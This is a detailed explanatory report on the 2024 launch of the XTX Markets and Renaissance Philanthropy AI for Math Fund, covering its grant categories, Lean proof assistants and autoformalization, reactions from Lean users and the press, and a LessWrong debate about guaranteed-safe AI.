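# The launch of the AI for Math Fund by Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX Markets, December 2024

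## What was announced on 5 December 2024, and who was behind it?

The AI for Math Fund gives grants for artificial intelligence tools, datasets and teaching materials meant to help mathematicians. XTX Markets, a London trading firm, and Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit in Washington, D.C., announced it on 5 December 2024. XTX Markets supplied the money, and Renaissance Philanthropy runs the fund. In the launch release, Renaissance Philanthropy (2024) gave the sum as $9.2 million and invited proposals from researchers, companies, nonprofits and software engineers. Each grant could be worth up to $1 million and last up to 24 months.

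The release gave no closing date. The dates were in the call for applications, which universities and mailing lists circulated over the following two weeks. According to UCSC's *Open Call* (2024), a notice to science faculty at the University of California, Santa Cruz, applicants had until 10 January 2025 to fill in a web form, which would take less than an hour. Renaissance would then invite some of them to send full proposals by 3 March and make its decisions between 7 and 11 April. Renaissance could change these dates at its "sole discretion".

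In *AI, Math, Open Source Funding Opportunity*, Masson (2024) forwarded a fuller version of the call to the developers of Sakai, an open-source system for running online courses. This version included an additional stage, an in-depth interview about the proposal. It also included the main condition of the funding, which was that grantees must make all code, data and research results openly available. Companies could apply if they kept the project separate from their ordinary business. The call sorted projects into four categories (software tools, datasets, field building and speculative "breakthrough ideas"), and Renaissance wanted people with a record in AI, mathematics or computer-checked proofs.

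### Proof assistants, Lean and Mathlib

Much of the call is hard to follow without some idea of what checking a proof by computer involves. Mathematicians normally publish a proof as an argument in prose and symbols, leaving out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A referee decides whether to believe it, and some errors get through. In *Proof Positive*, Tom Kalil, the chief executive of Renaissance, describes a 1965 proof by Norbert Roby in which a missing symbol made the argument invalid. A researcher noticed the error decades later, while a group at Imperial College London was rewriting the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a language that a computer can check.

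Mathematicians call that kind of rewriting formalization, and the software that does the checking is a proof assistant. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, the user first gives the software a definition: a number n is even if there is a whole number k with n = 2k. The user then states the theorem, that if a and b are even, so is a + b. The proof sets a = 2k and b = 2m, so that a + b = 2k + 2m = 2(k + m), where k + m is the whole number the definition requires. This takes one line on paper, but in a proof assistant every step must rest on a rule of logic or a fact already proved, such as the distributive law that lets the user factor out the 2. The user can type short commands, called tactics, to fill in routine steps. A small program at the core of the software, the kernel, then accepts or rejects the result.

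Nobody therefore has to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof, but people still have to read the theorem's statement. If the user had defined "even" wrongly, the kernel would still have accepted a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, is widely used in research mathematics. Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle, HOL, Mizar and Metamath are similar tools with their own communities. Many mathematicians are drawn to Lean by Mathlib, a library of definitions and theorems that volunteers have written and checked in it. Someone who wants to prove a new result about prime numbers can start from what is in Mathlib instead of building arithmetic up from the axioms. The library is still small compared with the published literature, and MIT News lists the shortage of formalized mathematics and the cost of producing more among the main obstacles to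 automating proof.

In automated theorem proving, the computer has to find a proof as well as check it. This is hard because each step allows a great many legal moves, and the one earlier result needed may be among many thousands in the library. AI suits this work because the kernel can reject bad guesses with little computation, so a system that is wrong most of the time can still find a correct proof. The fund's organisers made this central to the programme, though with human users in mind. In Bloomberg Law's *Billionaire Gerko’s XTX Markets Pours Millions Into AI for Math* (2024), Kalil described the ultimate goal as a "copilot" for mathematicians, like the assistants that programmers already had.

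### XTX Markets and Alex Gerko

Alex Gerko, a mathematician by training, traded currencies at Deutsche Bank and GSA Capital before founding XTX Markets in 2015. The firm's machine-learning models forecast the prices of more than 50,000 shares, bonds, currencies, commodities and cryptocurrencies, and its programs trade on those forecasts. According to the firm's own figures in Renaissance Philanthropy's release, it traded over $250 billion a day with just over 250 employees. It owned more than 25,000 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. Around the same time, XTX Markets was planning to put more than €1 billion into a data centre in Finland, over 100 times the $9.2 million for mathematicians.

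XTX Markets had already committed over £250 million to charities since 2017. More than £50 million of this went to British charities and educational institutions, largely to help pupils from poorer homes reach degrees and careers in mathematics. At least another £25 million supported exceptional mathematical talent around the world.

The nearest precedent for the fund was the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad Prize (AIMO Prize). XTX set it up in 2023 with $10 million to encourage AI models that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for secondary-school pupils. The company later announced plans for a $2 million AIMO progress prize and gave a €3 million research grant to Project Numina, a nonprofit that develops open AI models for mathematics. The prize pays after someone has succeeded at puzzles whose setters already know the answers,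 while the fund would pay in advance, mostly for things that working mathematicians might use. Gerko's stated reason for the fund was that AI was transforming other sciences and "we believe that mathematics will be next".

XTX Markets donated the $9.2 million, as Bloomberg Law reported, and Renaissance Philanthropy consistently calls the firm the "founding donor", though headlines tended to conflate it with Gerko. He controls a majority stake in XTX, according to Bloomberg's *Quant Trader Doubles Fortune to $11 Billion as XTX Profit Surges*, so in economic terms there is little difference between the firm's money and his. The distinction still matters when counting the fund's total, which excludes the $10 million Gerko gave in 2025 to Mathlib and to Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean. Renaissance Philanthropy, which took on a new Mathlib Initiative with part of that gift, credited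 the gift to Gerko and the fund to XTX. The fund's total later rose to $18 million and then, as Renaissance Philanthropy announced, to $31.5 million.

### Renaissance Philanthropy and its funds

Kalil launched Renaissance on 6 May 2024, seven months before the fund began. He had served on the staffs of Presidents Clinton and Obama and then as chief innovation officer of Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic venture of the former Google chief Eric Schmidt. Eric and Wendy Schmidt made the founding donation, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Former Clinton and Obama Science Staffer Launches New Philanthropic Organization* (2024). Renaissance begins its pitch with a figure from the consultancy Bridgespan, that very rich American families give away about 1.2 percent of their assets a year. Kalil thinks many would give more if they had the time or the expert staff to find good projects.

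His answer is to give them access to experts. Writing in Stanford Social Innovation Review, Kalil and Anna McKelvey describe a "thesis-driven" fund with three parts. The thesis states what the fund should achieve, by when and at what cost. A field leader, someone who knows the subject and the people in it, chooses the projects. An anchor donor contributes at least 20 to 30 percent of the target sum. The fund is modeled on venture capital, where investors give their money to a manager and judge the portfolio as a whole. The field leader makes all the decisions, whereas in many charitable collaborations each donor votes on each grant. Donors may offer advice and contacts but defer on strategy.

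One of their examples, Longevity Impetus Grants, shows how much freedom a fund leader can have. Martin Borch Jensen, a biologist of ageing, started it with backing from technology entrepreneurs. Renaissance Philanthropy's *Thesis-Driven Philanthropic Funds* describes how reviewers judged applications without knowing who had sent them and reached decisions in three weeks. The AI for Math Fund took longer, with about three months between the closing date for web forms and the first decisions. Under the model, the thesis for a fund should also estimate what would happen if the fund did not exist. The AI for Math Fund applied the same test to applicants in its launch release, which asked for projects unlikely to go ahead "under business-as-usual conditions".

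The new fund more than met the template's requirement for money, since XTX provided the entire opening sum. It is harder to see how the fund fitted the template on leadership, because the release quoted Gerko, Kalil and one adviser, Terence Tao, but named nobody as the fund's field leader. Sarah Constantin referred to "our advisors" in *AI for Math Fund announcement* (Constantin, 2024), a message to a mailing list for researchers in homotopy type theory, a branch of logic close to proof assistants. She was evidently writing on the fund's behalf, but gave no title for herself.

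Renaissance administered the programme. Renaissance Philanthropy's *AI for Math Fund* calls this work "subgranting", meaning that the nonprofit takes a donor's money and passes it on in smaller grants through open calls. For the first round, Renaissance published the call, screened the web forms, invited and assessed full proposals, interviewed applicants and awarded the grants. It offers all its funds services such as grant-making systems, personnel management and accounts, and helps them look for further donors.

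### The advisers and Terence Tao's part

Constantin's message listed seven advisers without their fields or employers. Tao is a professor of mathematics at the University of California, Los Angeles, and a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Anima Anandkumar, a professor of computing at the California Institute of Technology, works on general machine learning and earlier directed AI research at the chipmaker Nvidia. Three more have worked on getting language models to do mathematics: Sean Welleck of Carnegie Mellon University, Albert Q. Jiang of the French AI company Mistral, and Simon Frieder of Oxford, who led an early study of ChatGPT's mathematical abilities. Jia Deng of Princeton is best known for computer vision and has also worked on machine learning for theorem proving. The launch announcements do not give the field of the seventh adviser, Mike Frumkin.

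Tao was by far the most famous of the seven, and the launch drew on his fame. His role is well documented and fairly limited. In the release he said that coming AI tools could let mathematicians collaborate in ways that had been "previously impossible", and that he was delighted to work with the two organisations. He also publicised the call in a blog post, *AI for Math fund*, which described a grant programme focused on automated theorem proving, with "an initial $9.2 million", and gave the funding categories with example projects. On social media he added that he had agreed to serve on the advisory board and that private donations paid for the whole fund. He was still on the board in September 2025, when he posted about the first awards. These statements do not identify him as a founder, donor or director of the fund.

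XTX already knew Tao through its AIMO Prize, which had appointed him to its advisory committee ten months before the launch. The prize also appointed his fellow Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, the former American Olympiad coach Po-Shen Loh, the AI researcher Dan Roberts and Geoff Smith, a former president of the International Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO Prize, 2024).

It is less clear how much say the advisers had over the awards. The strongest wording is in a library database's abstract of a Bloomberg article by Irrera and Lee (2024), which describes the grants as "overseen by expert advisors like Terence Tao". This is weak evidence, because the abstract only summarises a news story, without any rules of procedure to support it, and "overseen" could mean anything from choosing the winners to reading an occasional progress report.

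The remaining evidence suggests that Renaissance chose which proposals to fund. The release promised a "rigorous assessment" of proposals but did not name the assessors. The call that Masson forwarded linked to the list of advisers but gave them no role in any of its three stages. Kalil and McKelvey describe a general model in which the fund's leader makes the decisions, and they do not mention an advisory board with a vote. A later job notice, *Technical Associate positoin at the AI for Math Fund*, lists assessing technical grant proposals among the duties of the fund's own staff, although hiring for later rounds is weak evidence about the first. The advisers probably gave opinions when asked, and Renaissance made the choice. The public announcements do not say whether the advisers scored applications or whether Tao read any.

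## What was the money meant to pay for, and why was a donor thought necessary?

Applicants had to fit their projects into one of four categories, each of which addressed a shortage that mathematicians and AI researchers faced at the end of 2024.

### The four categories

In the call that Masson forwarded, the longest list of examples was for production-grade software tools. Software that people could rely on every day was in short supply, unlike prototypes that were good enough for a paper. Renaissance wanted open-source programs that could translate ordinary mathematics into the language of a proof assistant, translate it back into readable prose, or suggest the next step of a proof. It also wanted links between proof assistants and computer algebra systems, the programs that mathematicians use to factor polynomials and solve equations. A computer algebra system normally gives an answer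 without a proof, but many answers are easy to check. A proof assistant can confirm a factorization, for example, by multiplying the factors together.

The call's datasets category covered formal theorems and proofs, problems in ordinary language, and benchmarks. One example was data for training AI to verify programs and write secure code. Training data were scarce. *Formal Mathematical Reasoning*, a position paper from the month of the launch (Yang, Poesia and colleagues, 2024), reported 161,483 theorems and 82,847 definitions in Mathlib. Mathlib was one of the largest collections of formal mathematics in existence, but that is very little text for training a language model.

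Field building meant textbooks, courses, documentation and user support. Too few people had the necessary expertise. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, illustrates the shortage in *Accelerating mathematics* (2026) with the Langlands programme, a web of mostly unsolved conjectures. Writing its central definitions in Lean requires expertise in both the mathematics and the software. Buzzard has tried to train doctoral students and postdocs in both, but technology companies keep hiring them. A good textbook would help train more such people, though it would not keep them in universities.

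The breakthrough ideas category was for projects with a high risk of failure, which lacked funding. One suggestion was to estimate how difficult each sub-problem of a proof will be. If a program has split a theorem into ten parts, a good estimate would let it focus its computing time on the hard ones, or drop the plan early if one part looks hopeless.

### Translating one sentence into Lean

Autoformalization, in which an AI system does the translating, came first among the software examples in both the launch release and the call. A small case shows why it is difficult. With Mathlib loaded, "the sum of two even numbers is even" can become:

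```lean
def EvenNumber (n : ℤ) : Prop := ∃ k : ℤ, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_of_evens (a b : ℤ)
    (ha : EvenNumber a) (hb : EvenNumber b) :
    EvenNumber (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by rw [hk, hm, mul_add]⟩
```

The symbol ℤ means the whole numbers, including negative ones, and ∃ means "there exists". The top line defines an even number, and `ha` and `hb` are the theorem's two assumptions. Everything after `by` is the proof, which follows the one on paper. The `obtain` lines produce k and m, and the last line supplies k + m and applies the distributive law, which is named `mul_add` in Mathlib.

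If Lean accepts this, the conclusion follows from the assumptions and definitions for every pair of whole numbers. This guarantee depends only on Lean's kernel and a few standard axioms, which Lean can list.

Replacing ℤ with ℚ, the symbol for fractions, in all three places makes the definition count n as even if n is twice some fraction. This is true of every number. For example, 7 is "even" because 7 = 2 × 3.5. Lean accepts the same proof with no further change. The theorem is true and the proof is valid, but the result is no longer about even numbers.

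*Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* (Naskręcki, 2026) gives an example of a different fault. The original claim is that every prime above 2 is odd, but the Lean version also assumes that the prime equals 4. Since 4 is not prime, no number satisfies the assumptions, and Lean can prove anything from contradictory assumptions.

Training data for translation are expensive because the kernel cannot check a statement against what the mathematician meant. Each example pairs an ordinary sentence with its formal counterpart. Lean can reject only formal statements that break the rules of the language, so someone fluent in both Lean and ordinary mathematical language has to read the rest. Yang and colleagues write that a lack of such pairs long held autoformalization back, and that language models can help by generating them. However, many of the generated statements have to be discarded.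 *Lean-GAP* (2026) cites an earlier dataset project, FormalMATH, whose checks of meaning rejected 60.7 percent of the statements that Lean had accepted as well formed.

People make these mistakes too. miniF2F, a standard benchmark, has 488 competition problems, each written in both ordinary and formal language. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found that the two versions disagreed for more than half of the problems, and that 16 problems had no solution as written. *ReForm* (2025) found semantic errors in only 16.4 percent of miniF2F's formal statements, and in 38.5 percent of those in another benchmark, ProofNet. The miniF2F figures probably differ because the two teams counted different things. Ospanov and colleagues included simplifications, such as a formal version that states the answer when the original competition asked contestants to find it.

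Having a second AI system judge the translations could save labour. Ospanov and colleagues tested this on a translator called Herald. An automated judge passed 97.5 percent of its translations of the miniF2F test problems, while human reviewers passed 62.7 percent. For another translator, Kimina, the figures were much closer, at 98.4 and 90.6 percent. *ReForm* reports that AI and human scores for its own system differed by less than two points on miniF2F and by about four on ProofNet. Automatic judging can therefore work, but finding out whether it has worked takes a fair amount of human checking.

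Mathematicians were still doing that checking in 2026. Five of them, from graduate students to faculty, reviewed and revised the statements in *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for judging translations. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) reports that when AI agents translate a whole textbook and an early statement is wrong, later agents work around it instead of repairing it. The errors pile up until a human expert rewrites the original statement and has everything that depends on it proved again.

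A project at Imperial gives an idea of the labour involved. According to Imperial College London's *Generous donation to advance AI for mathematics*, Buzzard planned to recruit four postgraduate researchers for two years to help build a dataset. The student newspaper Felix (2025) reported a target of at least 100 recent theorems, with the definitions they depend on. If the group completes exactly 100, each theorem will take about one person-month, even with machines supplying the proofs.

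### The reasons given at the launch

Kalil's "copilot" was the most concrete reason given on launch day, and it closely matches the call's request for models that suggest proof steps. But Kalil also told Bloomberg Law that the work could help researchers, "or the AI itself", make new discoveries. So from the first day, the stated aim included a system that might do some of the mathematician's job as well as one that assists with it.

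Tao's reason was collaboration. In a conventional joint paper, each author has to trust the others or check their work, which keeps most teams small. Timothy Gowers tried to get past this limit in 2009 with the Polymath Project, which invited anyone with something to say about a problem to contribute online, according to Quanta Magazine. Tao took part, but people still had to read and judge each contribution. With a proof assistant, a stranger can submit a piece of a proof and the software's kernel checks whether it is valid, so the organisers need to agree only on the statements to be proved. According to Quanta Magazine's *Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*, Tao has predicted projects in which hundreds of mathematicians work together and computers replace human referees.

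There is good evidence that collaboration through Lean can work. Naskręcki describes the Equational Theories Project, in which human volunteers and automatic provers settled all 22,028,942 possible implications among 4,694 algebraic laws, and Lean checked every one. The laws are short and the problem splits naturally into millions of separate pieces, which is not true of most research. But Tao and two colleagues also took only about three weeks to formalize a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, a much more typical piece of mathematics. Shafto (2026), in *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, calls such efforts an amazing advance in collaboration but says their cost would be "prohibitive" if repeated across the mathematical literature. Lean removes much of the need for trust between collaborators, but they still have to translate the mathematics into Lean, and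 the fund's AI tools were supposed to reduce that work.

In the release, Kalil also named "the reasoning capability of AI systems". The idea is to train a model using feedback from a proof assistant, which accepts or rejects the model's proofs. Yang and colleagues argue that this feedback can make up for scarce human-written data and prevent plausible but false arguments from counting as proofs. This is the weakest of the reasons for philanthropy, because AI companies already had a strong incentive to improve reasoning. Buzzard, writing in 2026, thinks the evidence favours leaving language models to those companies, since it is unclear that anyone with less than billions to spend could compete.

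The last reason given at the launch was what Kalil called "the synthesis of verifiable code", meaning programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification. Engineers have long been able to produce such proofs by hand, but Yang and colleagues note that the cost has restricted the method to the most safety-critical systems. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a later example. A general-purpose AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing a file and then decompressing it returns the original, for every compression level and any file under a gigabyte. Here too, the formal statement does not capture everything intended, because a program that compressed nothing could satisfy the theorem. It therefore matters that the new version also passed zlib's ordinary tests.

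### What Kalil added in April 2025

Four months after the launch, Kalil made the case to a wider audience in *Proof Positive*, writing mostly about security and errors in proofs. The call had already asked for data on secure code, but Kalil now wrote of "foolproof, hack-proof code", safer financial transactions, self-driving cars and aviation controls, and of checking encryption protocols before anyone exploits them. "Hack-proof" is an overstatement, because a proof covers only the properties that somebody thought to write down, and an attacker can exploit anything they left out. Proofs about encryption also usually assume that some mathematical problem is hard to solve, which a proof assistant cannot confirm.

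The argument from errors is that proofs have become so long and complex that referees miss things. Kalil's one example is the missing symbol in Roby's 1965 proof. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández (2025), in *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra*, explain what went wrong. Roby was studying an algebra, written Γ(M), that can be built from a simpler object M. It is an ingredient of crystalline cohomology, one of the tools behind the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He needed to move the construction from one number system, R, to another, S. The correct rule, which he had proved himself in earlier work, is

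S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗ M).

In words, building the algebra and then moving it to S gives the same result as moving M to S and then building the algebra. In the faulty proof, Roby left out "S ⊗" and wrote Γ_S(M) on the right side of the formula. He then used this incorrect version to construct the structure whose existence he was trying to prove.

Kalil is right that the argument fails as written, but the theorem is true. Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had already sketched a sound proof along the same lines, and Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández cite another published proof. The episode shows that formalization can catch a slip in a paper that other mathematicians have built on. It does not show that false theorems are common, and Kalil does not estimate how many there might be. He also does not credit AI with finding the slip. The episode supports using AI only if translating proofs by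 hand is too slow to cover much of the literature. That is plausible, since Ospanov and colleagues think a formal proof might take a person ten times as long to write as an ordinary one.

### The business-as-usual test

Universities, governments and companies already finance plenty of useful mathematics, so these reasons do not explain why a donor was needed. In the launch release, Renaissance required that a project be unlikely to happen without the grant. UCSC's notice described the gap as work "not adequately supported by either traditional funding agencies or industry". Renaissance's later *AI for Math Fund: 2025 Winners* describes projects that matter to the field but that "no one academic or industry lab has the incentive" to do.

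This is the usual economic argument for subsidising a public good. Once an open library exists, anyone can use it without paying, and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Whoever builds it bears the whole cost but receives only a small part of the benefit, so too few people build such things.

University hiring committees look mainly at papers. A new theorem or method yields a paper, but keeping a tool working through two years of changes to Lean generally does not. On the Lean community's Zulip forum the day after the launch, Shreyas Srinivas blamed academic hiring for the neglect of usable tools. Buzzard likewise writes that universities are typically unwilling to employ people to expand a library, because mathematicians do not traditionally recognise the skill. When he wrote, more than 2,000 contributions to Mathlib were waiting for expert review. Steven Clontz pointed out in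 the same Zulip discussion that some institutions would count winning a grant as professional development, even if they gave no credit for the software.

The argument fits tools, datasets and documentation well, but it fits breakthrough ideas less well because universities do reward original ideas when they succeed. The risk of failure holds researchers back from pursuing such ideas, so they need a funder willing to lose money rather than one willing to pay for unglamorous work.

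A company that pays experts to build a dataset or a prover may want to keep it from competitors, and if it gives the work away, it needs another way to recover the cost. Companies have still shared a good deal since the fund's launch. Google DeepMind started an open collection of conjectures stated in Lean in May 2025. The AI company Harmonic opened its prover, Aristotle, to the public and has also given money to Lean FRO.

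These cases count against the strong version of the argument, that industry will not pay for shared goods at all. They are easier to reconcile with a weaker version, that companies can be expected to pay for shared goods that make their own products more valuable and to neglect others, such as documentation for a proof assistant they never use. Harmonic, for example, gains when Lean improves because its system writes proofs in Lean. Giving the public access to a prover is also less than the fund required of its grantees, who had to release their code and data.

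Public money now supports similar work through expMath, a programme at DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. It pays teams to develop AI that breaks proofs into parts and formalizes them. Shafto, who manages the programme, said in February 2026 that it was about to announce its teams, and UCLA (2026) reported that Tao was working with one of them. The programme overlaps considerably with the fund's software category. The fund's claim may still have been right in December 2024, but expMath makes it harder to repeat in later rounds. Even so, the need may be far larger than either source of money. *The Infinity Project*, a proposal from the Washington think tank IFP, puts the cost of formalizing all of mathematics at $112.5 million over five years, about 12 times the fund's opening sum.

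Renaissance Philanthropy has also loosened the test. In the launch release, the fund sought projects "unlikely to occur" without support. By the first awards, the wording had become "less likely to happen", which Renaissance kept in 2026 alongside a requirement that projects could advance the field as a whole. A project with a 90 percent chance of going ahead without a grant fails the original test, but passes the newer one if a grant raises that chance to 95 percent.

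Either version is hard to apply, because the applicants know most about their other options and have a reason to play them down. The best check would be to follow the applicants whom Renaissance turned down. If most of them found other money and released the same open tools at about the same time, that would be strong evidence against the argument that a donor was necessary, since the winners presumably had stronger proposals and should have found other money more easily. If most of the rejected projects were abandoned, that would be weaker evidence in the fund's favour, because some of them may have been poor projects.

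## How did the press, proof-assistant users and AI safety readers react?

Most press coverage came straight from the release, but Bloomberg did the most reporting of its own. Its journalists interviewed Kalil the day before the announcement, so the Bloomberg Law story included the word "copilot" and the suggestion that AI might make discoveries itself, neither of which is in the release. Irrera and Lee (2024) also reported in *Billionaire Gerko's XTX Gives Millions to Make AI Better at Math* that XTX had a new division for machine-learning researchers. The library abstract of their article mentions no critic, but at four sentences it could easily have left one out.

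A general news site ran its own article the same day. Its quotations from Gerko, Kalil and Tao all came from the release, but the reporter had also read the application page. There, the fund anticipated "a vast expansion in mathematical knowledge" once machines could generate and verify rigorous claims, a much bolder prospect than a copilot.

The trade press added almost nothing. Markets Media's *XTX Markets is Founding Donor of AI for Math Fund* (2024) reprints the press release nearly word for word and credits it to XTX Markets at the bottom. Low (2024), in *Renaissance Philanthropy and XTX Markets Launch $9 million AI for Mathematics Fund*, rewrote the opening, converted the $1 million maximum grant into £790,000 and kept the same three quotations. An Italian news site reposted Renaissance Philanthropy's release without the list of four funding categories, so the phrase "one of the following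 categories:" is followed directly by a sentence about the founding donor.

Neither the news site nor the trade press quoted a critic, or any working mathematician besides Tao, who was advising the fund. This coverage is weak evidence of what mathematicians thought, because reporters on financial trade sites seldom look for an opposing view on a $9.2 million donation.

### The calls to users of proof assistants

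The fund also wrote directly to the people most likely to apply. On launch day Constantin sent the call to the Metamath mailing list, then to the homotopy type theory list about an hour and a half later. Users of HOL, Coq (now Rocq) and Mizar got almost the same text with the name of their system inserted. On the Coq forum, for example, the fund especially welcomed projects on AI and proof assistants "(including Coq)".

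In the archives, the Metamath message has 74 views and Constantin's message on homotopy type theory has 51, and neither has any replies. The lack of replies is hard to interpret, since anyone who liked the idea could simply fill in the web form. The messages do show that the fund was not meant for Lean alone. Even so, Morrison (2025) found in *AI for Math fund projects* that the abstracts of 17 of the first 29 awards mentioned Lean.

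### What Lean users asked for

Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, started the only substantial discussion among proof-assistant users, on the Lean Zulip forum late on 5 December 2024. Morrison hoped that applicants and the fund would focus on practical tools that many people would use, rather than "research notes about tools that aren't usable in practice". Morrison then listed twelve missing pieces of "basic infrastructure", but acknowledged that people were already working on some of them.

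The first item on the list was a framework for connecting Lean to language models. A model usually replies in a mixture of prose and code, so a program has to pick out the code, run it in Lean, collect the error messages and the statements still to be proved, and send these back so the model can try again. Without a shared framework, each research group writes this program for itself. Morrison wanted a framework that would work with any model, and a `#formalize` command built on top of it.

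Another item was a replacement for the Lean REPL, which Morrison described as past its use-by date. REPL stands for "read, evaluate, print, loop" because the program reads a piece of Lean code, runs it, returns the result and waits for more. An AI system needs something like this because it cannot watch an editor for the red underlining that marks errors.

Morrison also asked for a tool for "indexing sorries". In Lean, a user who can't yet prove a step can write `sorry` in its place, and Lean will carry on with a warning. Public projects contain many of these gaps. The tool would find each one and record its location and the exact versions of the project and its dependencies, so that anyone could reload the unfinished proof as its author left it. This would give people building AI provers problems that somebody wants solved, unlike most competition problems.

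Plausible, a Lean library that looks for counterexamples, was on the list as a proof of concept that needed to become a real tool. If a user claims that the sum of two odd numbers is odd, trying 1 + 3 refutes the claim before anyone spends time trying to prove it. This kind of testing would catch some bad translations, but not the one in which the definition of "even" accidentally covers every fraction, because that theorem is true and has no counterexample.

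The last item was data for training models to estimate how likely a statement is to be true and how long its proof will be. The fund's call had listed a similar idea, estimating the difficulty of sub-problems, under high-risk breakthroughs, but Morrison regarded the data for it as infrastructure.

### Premise selection, and why a good model is not yet a tool

Jason Rute, who builds AI tools for Lean, agreed with Morrison and used premise selection to explain what a usable tool requires. Premise selection means picking the few results in a large library that are likely to help with a proof. Suppose a user is proving that a + b is even and has reached 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). The useful fact is the distributive law, `mul_add`, but Mathlib has more than 160,000 other theorems. A beginner may not know the law's name, and an automatic prover that tries every theorem will run out of time.

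One common design uses keys and queries. A model converts every theorem p in the library into a list of n numbers, its key k(p), and converts the statement to be proved, g, into a list of the same length, the query q(g). The program then scores each theorem by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

score(g, p) = q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + qₙkₙ

The model shows the user the highest-scoring theorems. A research team can train it on existing proofs, where the theorems each proof uses are known. The team can then measure how often the right theorems rank near the top and publish the result.

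Rute asked practical questions that such a paper would not cover, starting with where the program stores the keys. If each key has 768 four-byte numbers, a common size, the keys for Mathlib take up about 500 megabytes, and retraining the model means computing all of them again. He also asked what happens when someone changes a theorem, or when the user has just written a new definition in the current file. Mathlib's automatic checks could compute new keys whenever a contributor changes the library. Lean already saves compiled files so that users don't have to recheck everything on their own machines, and Rute wondered whether the keys could be distributed with those files.

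Keeping the model on a server would spare users the download but create other problems. The server must match its suggestions to the user's versions of Lean and Mathlib, or it may recommend a theorem that has since been renamed. Users may not want to send unpublished work to someone else's computer. It is also unclear whether the server should suggest theorems from parts of Mathlib that the user hasn't loaded. They might be exactly what the proof needs, but Lean can't use them until the user imports the right file.

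Lean's kernel rejects false proofs, but wrong suggestions still waste the user's time, and a user who gets too many will switch the tool off. A premise selector also has to be fast and inexpensive to run, and a larger model that scores higher on a benchmark may be slow and expensive. Rute wanted teams to include AI researchers, people who can write extensions to Lean itself, and ordinary Lean users, and worried that too little attention was being given, "including by me", to the people using current tools.

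Leni Aniva, the main developer of the tool Pantograph, expected different groups to build different parts, such as data extraction and proof search. Rute had no objection as long as the parts worked together, which had so far been a strength of Lean and Mathlib. A participant called GasStationManager thought that the people with the most reason to build tools were those who needed them for some further purpose, though many were not Lean experts, and suggested pairing them with experts. Aniva preferred that they file feature requests, but GasStationManager pointed out that this only works if the tool already exists.

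### Who maintains a tool when the grant ends?

The fund pays for at most two years, and Shreyas Srinivas asked the forum who would maintain the tools after that and who would pay for the work. Even a finished tool needs maintenance, because Lean and Mathlib keep changing. The fund's requirement to release the code allows someone else to take over but doesn't give anyone an incentive to do so.

Steven Clontz proposed a journal that would publish short papers describing work on mathematical infrastructure. College tenure and promotion committees could then count the work as scholarship. Srinivas thought it could help but wanted a broader definition of scholarship. Clontz agreed that broadening the definition was also important, but harder, and described the journal as a patch for outdated ways of evaluating faculty. The journal would help someone with a university post who is deciding how to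 spend their time, but it would do little for a programmer whose salary came from the grant.

Aniva's Pantograph already did several of the things on Morrison's list. It lets other programs run Lean, extracts training data from it and loads unfinished proofs marked with `sorry`. Morrison had named it among the existing tools for extracting data, adding that "we could do better". Aniva expected to maintain Pantograph for as long as the main research project using it was active, and said that other researchers in the same Stanford laboratory could take it over afterwards. Most academic software probably survives this way. The plan is reasonable for Pantograph, but it would work poorly for a tool whose author changes subject or leaves for a company.

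Gerko's later $10 million gift is a partial answer. Renaissance Philanthropy describes the resulting Mathlib Initiative as "professionalizing and scaling" the library. Paid staff can look after Lean and Mathlib, but the separate tools that grantees build on top still need their own maintainers. Renaissance did share Morrison's aim. When it announced the first winners, it said it wanted tools easy enough for mathematicians to adopt. The thread may have had no influence on this, because the call had asked for production-grade software before Morrison posted.

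Only six people took part in the discussion on a forum for Lean users between 5 and 8 December, and at least three of them were building tools of the kind the fund might pay for. Their comments are good evidence of what Lean lacked, but they can't show whether a typical geometer or statistician wanted AI tools or had heard of the fund. Opinion among mathematicians was also about to shift, so even a proper survey in December 2024 would soon have been out of date. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes mathematicians who had dismissed AI models as too error-prone but began using them after the models did well on Olympiad problems.

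### The argument on LessWrong

The text of Renaissance Philanthropy's release also appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI. The Lean users had argued about how to spend the money well, but the first objection on LessWrong was that "it's not actually clear" anyone should want to advance AI for mathematics at all. About ten comments followed, enough to show what arguments people had but not how many readers held them.

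A defender replied that such work is critical for "guaranteed safe AI". Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, use the term for a family of methods with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then provides a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. In a simple case, the proof would establish that

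P_w(the system violates the specification) ≤ ε for every w in W,

where W is a set of world models, P_w is the probability according to model w, and ε is the highest risk that society will accept. For software that controls an electricity grid, W would cover the plausible patterns of demand and equipment failure, and ε might be a one-in-a-thousand chance of a major blackout per year.

For a complicated system, that proof may be far too long for people to write. In *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis for a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, Dalrymple (2024) set out a plan in which advanced AI models search for the proofs and a separate program checks them. So the defender was right that the approach needs AI that is good at proving things. ARIA's *Opportunity Seeds* (2025), a safety funding call published nearly six weeks after the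 fund's launch, also reflected this need by asking for ways to measure AI's ability in theorem proving, autoformalization and verified software.

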